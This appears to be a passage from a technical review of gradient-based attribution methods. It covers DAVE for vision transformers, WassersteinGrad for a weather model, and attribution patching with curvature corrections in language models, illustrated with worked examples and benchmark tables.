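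A standard vision transformer turns patches into tokens with a convolution that has a stride of 16, which can leave a grid in the gradient that repeats every 16 pixels. The model does no further downsampling, which may be why FORGrad helped it less than it helped convolutional networks.

### Splitting the gradient of a vision transformer

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer as a linear map L that depends on the layer's own input X, plus a constant B. In an attention layer, L contains the attention weights. In layer normalisation, it contains the division by the standard deviation. The product rule then splits the derivative into two parts:

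$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B, \qquad DF = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{(D L(X))\,X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

The effective transformation is what the layer does to this input, and the operator variation is how that transformation would change if the input changed. Take f(x) = x(1 + 0.02 sin(100x)) at x = 1. The effective transformation is 0.99, and multiplying it by x gives the exact output. The operator variation is 1.72, so the full gradient is 2.71. The factor in brackets stays between 0.98 and 1.02, but its small, rapid oscillations account for most of the gradient.

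DAVE discards the operator variation by treating every L as a constant during the backward pass. In a ReLU network this would change nothing, because L consists of fixed weights and 0-or-1 switches, whose derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Shattering comes from L having different values at different inputs, so operator variation is an additional source of noise, and removing it does not remove shattering.

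The part DAVE discards can also contain real information. If a dog's collar matters only because it directs attention to the dog's face, its influence runs through the attention weights, and DAVE omits it. The surrogate-function objection to SmoothGrad therefore applies to DAVE in another form, since the map no longer gives the network's full sensitivity.

What remains still shows the patch grid. DAVE therefore flips, shifts and slightly rotates the image, adds Gaussian noise, and computes the effective transformation for each altered copy. It then undoes the flip, shift and rotation and averages the results. The object's features line up again, but the grid does not, because it stayed fixed to the pixel array. The final map is this average multiplied by the image.

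Wróbel and colleagues discard the operator variation before averaging so that its large swings don't affect the average. In the example, the standard deviation near x = 1 is about 1.41 for the full slope and 0.014 for the effective transformation. After 50 samples, the sampling errors are 0.20 and 0.002, respectively.

They tested the maps with GridPG, the image-grid test that Rao and colleagues ran on convolutional networks. The table gives the scores in percent, and chance is 25%. AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. The four networks have the same architecture but were trained differently.

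| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 30.18 | 31.48 | 33.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 | 36.11 | 31.68 | 36.98 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 | 55.47 | 52.27 | 49.99 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

SmoothGrad stayed within two points of gradient times input on every network, so averaging over noise alone made almost no difference. DAVE had the best score on all four networks. On ordinary photographs with a box around the object, it led on three networks but trailed Chefer-LRP on ViT-B, 78.60% to 80.82%. It also did well when Wróbel and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should leave the class probability unchanged.

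These results do not show which step is responsible for the improvement, because the effect of each step appears only in example images. A useful control would be to average gradient times input over the same shifts and rotations. If that scored nearly as well, the operator variation would matter less than the grid.

### Does input noise move the attribution?

DAVE can realign the attribution maps because it made the shifts itself. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* argues that random noise on the input also moves attributions, but by amounts that are not known in advance. Max-pooling can cause this movement in a convolutional network. In an attention layer, the attention weights are a factor in the gradient, so noise that redirects attention also redirects the gradient.

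The paper presents its argument about attention as motivation. The argument relies on a model of tokens as interacting particles that gather into clusters, in which different noise can lead to different clusters. The paper also cites a proof that no single constant limits how strongly self-attention can react to a change in its input. The proof rules out a universal guarantee of stability, but it does not show that typical noise has a large effect.

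If noise does move attributions, averaging pixel by pixel blurs them. Suppose one noisy copy puts all its attribution at position 3 and another at position 7. SmoothGrad returns two peaks of half the height. WassersteinGrad returns one peak at position 5. It turns each gradient map into a distribution $\mu_i$ by taking absolute values and dividing by their sum, then looks for the distribution that is closest to all of them:

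$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_2^2(\mu, \mu_i)$$

Here $W_2^2$ is the smallest possible sum, over all ways of rearranging one distribution into the other, of each amount of attribution moved times the square of the distance it moves. The result, called a Wasserstein barycenter, is suitable when both copies highlight the same feature at different positions. If they highlighted two different features, the barycenter would still put attribution at position 5, which neither map had marked. Taking absolute values also loses the sign, which a second variant restores by multiplying the barycenter by the plain gradient.

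The tests used a weather model that combines convolution and attention, so they do not isolate the effect of attention. Each attribution map showed how the forecast of rain around Paris depended on the west–east wind high above France. Noise that worsened the forecast by less than 1% moved the map's centre of mass by 10 to 15 km, or four to six grid points. When the model fed its own forecasts back in for five hours, the map's brightest point moved by up to 115 km.

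A shift in the brightest point is weak evidence of movement, because in a speckled map a small change in strength can make a distant point the brightest. A shift in the centre of mass is better evidence, since independent changes at more than 300,000 positions would mostly cancel. But the centre of mass would also shift if one region became brighter without moving.

The improvement in faithfulness was small. Faithfulness here means the share of masking levels, from 1% to 15% of the map, at which hiding the top-ranked positions changed the forecast more than hiding random ones. For the five-hour forecasts, the barycenter scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017. The paper reports a much larger gain in stability, with the pattern of the barycenter's one-hour maps changing about 21 times less than that of SmoothGrad's.

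Some of that stability comes from blurring. The barycenter's maps were less concentrated than SmoothGrad's, although the method is meant to prevent blur. The calculation includes a smoothing term, which makes the method feasible on large maps. In a test on 25 events, raising this term from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the instability score from 0.35 to 0.06 but also lowered sparseness from 0.32 to 0.20.

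### Attribution patching in language models

In language models, researchers often want to know which internal component caused an output. Activation patching answers this by experiment. It runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a swapped name, replaces one internal activation a from one run with its counterpart a + δ from the other, and records how much an output score M changes. A large model has too many components to test this way. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from a single backward pass:

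$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

This resembles gradient times input, with the change δ in place of the input. It has a big advantage over saliency maps for studying gradient errors, because activation patching gives the correct answer for any component we measure.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error mainly to curvature. The gradient describes a straight line, and the score bends away from it as the activation changes. The largest missing term is

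$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. One extra backward pass is enough to compute this term without building H. If δ is large, the correction can overshoot, so they also divide the change into several steps and correct each one. For M = a³ and a change from 1 to 2, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Predicted change (true value 7) |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 3 |
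| With the second-order term, one step | 6 |
| With the second-order term, two steps | 6.75 |
| Gradient averaged along the whole path | 7 |

In this example, the gradient rises smoothly from 3 to 12 and is nearly the same at neighbouring points, so there is no shattering. The estimate fails because the change is too large for a straight line to approximate well.

Most of the curvature is in the rest of the network rather than in the component itself. Across three model families, the full curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The next table shows the estimates' errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects. In the name task, the model has to choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence, and in the factual task it has to recall a fact.

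| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Path average, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |

With five steps, the correction roughly matches the path average, which is Integrated Gradients applied to the patch. For Pythia, a single step doubled the error. Such errors can change how components rank. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

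On Gemma, both methods stop near 40% error, which is puzzling because their error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. Using too few steps doesn't obviously explain this, since on Pythia the path average was no better with about 40 steps (18.77%) than with ten. The gradients and the patching experiment may not have measured exactly the same change.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses another regularity: a few components cause most of the error, and each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. A few exact measurements can therefore supply corrections for the rest. Averaging over more prompts would not remove these errors, because they are a consistent bias.

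### Is layer normalisation to blame?

Researchers had suspected layer normalisation in particular. After subtracting the mean, it keeps a vector's direction and discards its length, so the derivative along the vector is zero. If a patch reverses the vector, the normalised output also reverses, but the gradient-based estimate of the change is zero.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant, one layer at a time, and trained the model a little further after each removal. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. On 480 prompts from the name task, the researchers compared attribution patching with activation patching in the smallest GPT-2, a copy that had the same extra training but kept layer normalisation,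 and the copy without it.

The estimates did not improve. Averaged over layers, accuracy changed by −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), where a positive value would have meant smaller errors. The test covers one small model and one task, and the extra training may have introduced new curvature elsewhere. Removing layer normalisation did eliminate the 49% error in a simpler calculation, the direct effect of an attention head on the logits. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit attribution patching, which is compatible with the curvature that Zhang and Wang found throughout the rest of the network.

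### Overrated components in early layers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found an error that does depend on the layer. He trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort short sequences of numbers. He then ranked their 20 components by the size of the training loss's gradient with respect to each component's weights, and again by how much accuracy dropped when he replaced the component's output with its average. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one of the ten sorting runs it was −0.18.

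Across the sorting runs, the gradient greatly overrated 21 attention heads in the second layer and none in the last. It greatly underrated one head in the second layer and 17 in the last. These results don't show shattering, because shattering concerns whether gradients at different inputs agree, and Ye measured only the gradients' size.

Ye's explanation is redundancy, meaning that the components can stand in for one another. Removing one overrated component reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing all of a run's overrated components together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage, but that compares the joint loss with the loss from a single component. With three or four overrated heads per run, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, so the joint loss is nearer four times that sum. This is still strong evidence of redundancy.

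Redundancy can make gradients misleading even when the score is linear. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score, and the answer is correct whenever the score exceeds 0.5. The gradient of the score with respect to each component is constant at 1. Removing either component leaves the answer correct, but removing both makes it wrong. The gradient therefore overstates how much removing one component affects accuracy, though not how much removing both does.

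Ye measured gradients with respect to weights in tiny models, so his results may not carry over to attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by a specific change in activation. In a preliminary check of one run, the gradient ranking disagreed with activation patching (correlation −0.445).

### What averaging along a path can reduce

For a change to a single component, averaging the gradient along the path gives the exact effect, by the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. This holds whether the gradient changes slowly or fluctuates wildly, so in principle a path average removes the errors from both curvature and shattering. A few steps can be enough when the gradient changes slowly, but an erratic gradient needs enough steps to sample many of its fluctuations.

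Redundancy is different because the result depends on which components the path changes. Suppose the score is the smaller of a + b and 1, and components a and b both start at 1. Along the path that removes only a, the gradient is zero throughout, which correctly gives no effect. Along the path that removes both together, the gradient is zero for the first half and 1 for each component in the second, so each gets a credit of 0.5. Adding steps to the first path would not show that the pair matters. That requires the joint path, and with many components there are too many combinations to try them all.

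Averaging gradients along a path also adds them up position by position, so it does not realign features that have moved. On the four vision transformers, Integrated Gradients localised better than SmoothGrad by 0.2 to 5.9 points but scored at least 14 points below DAVE.
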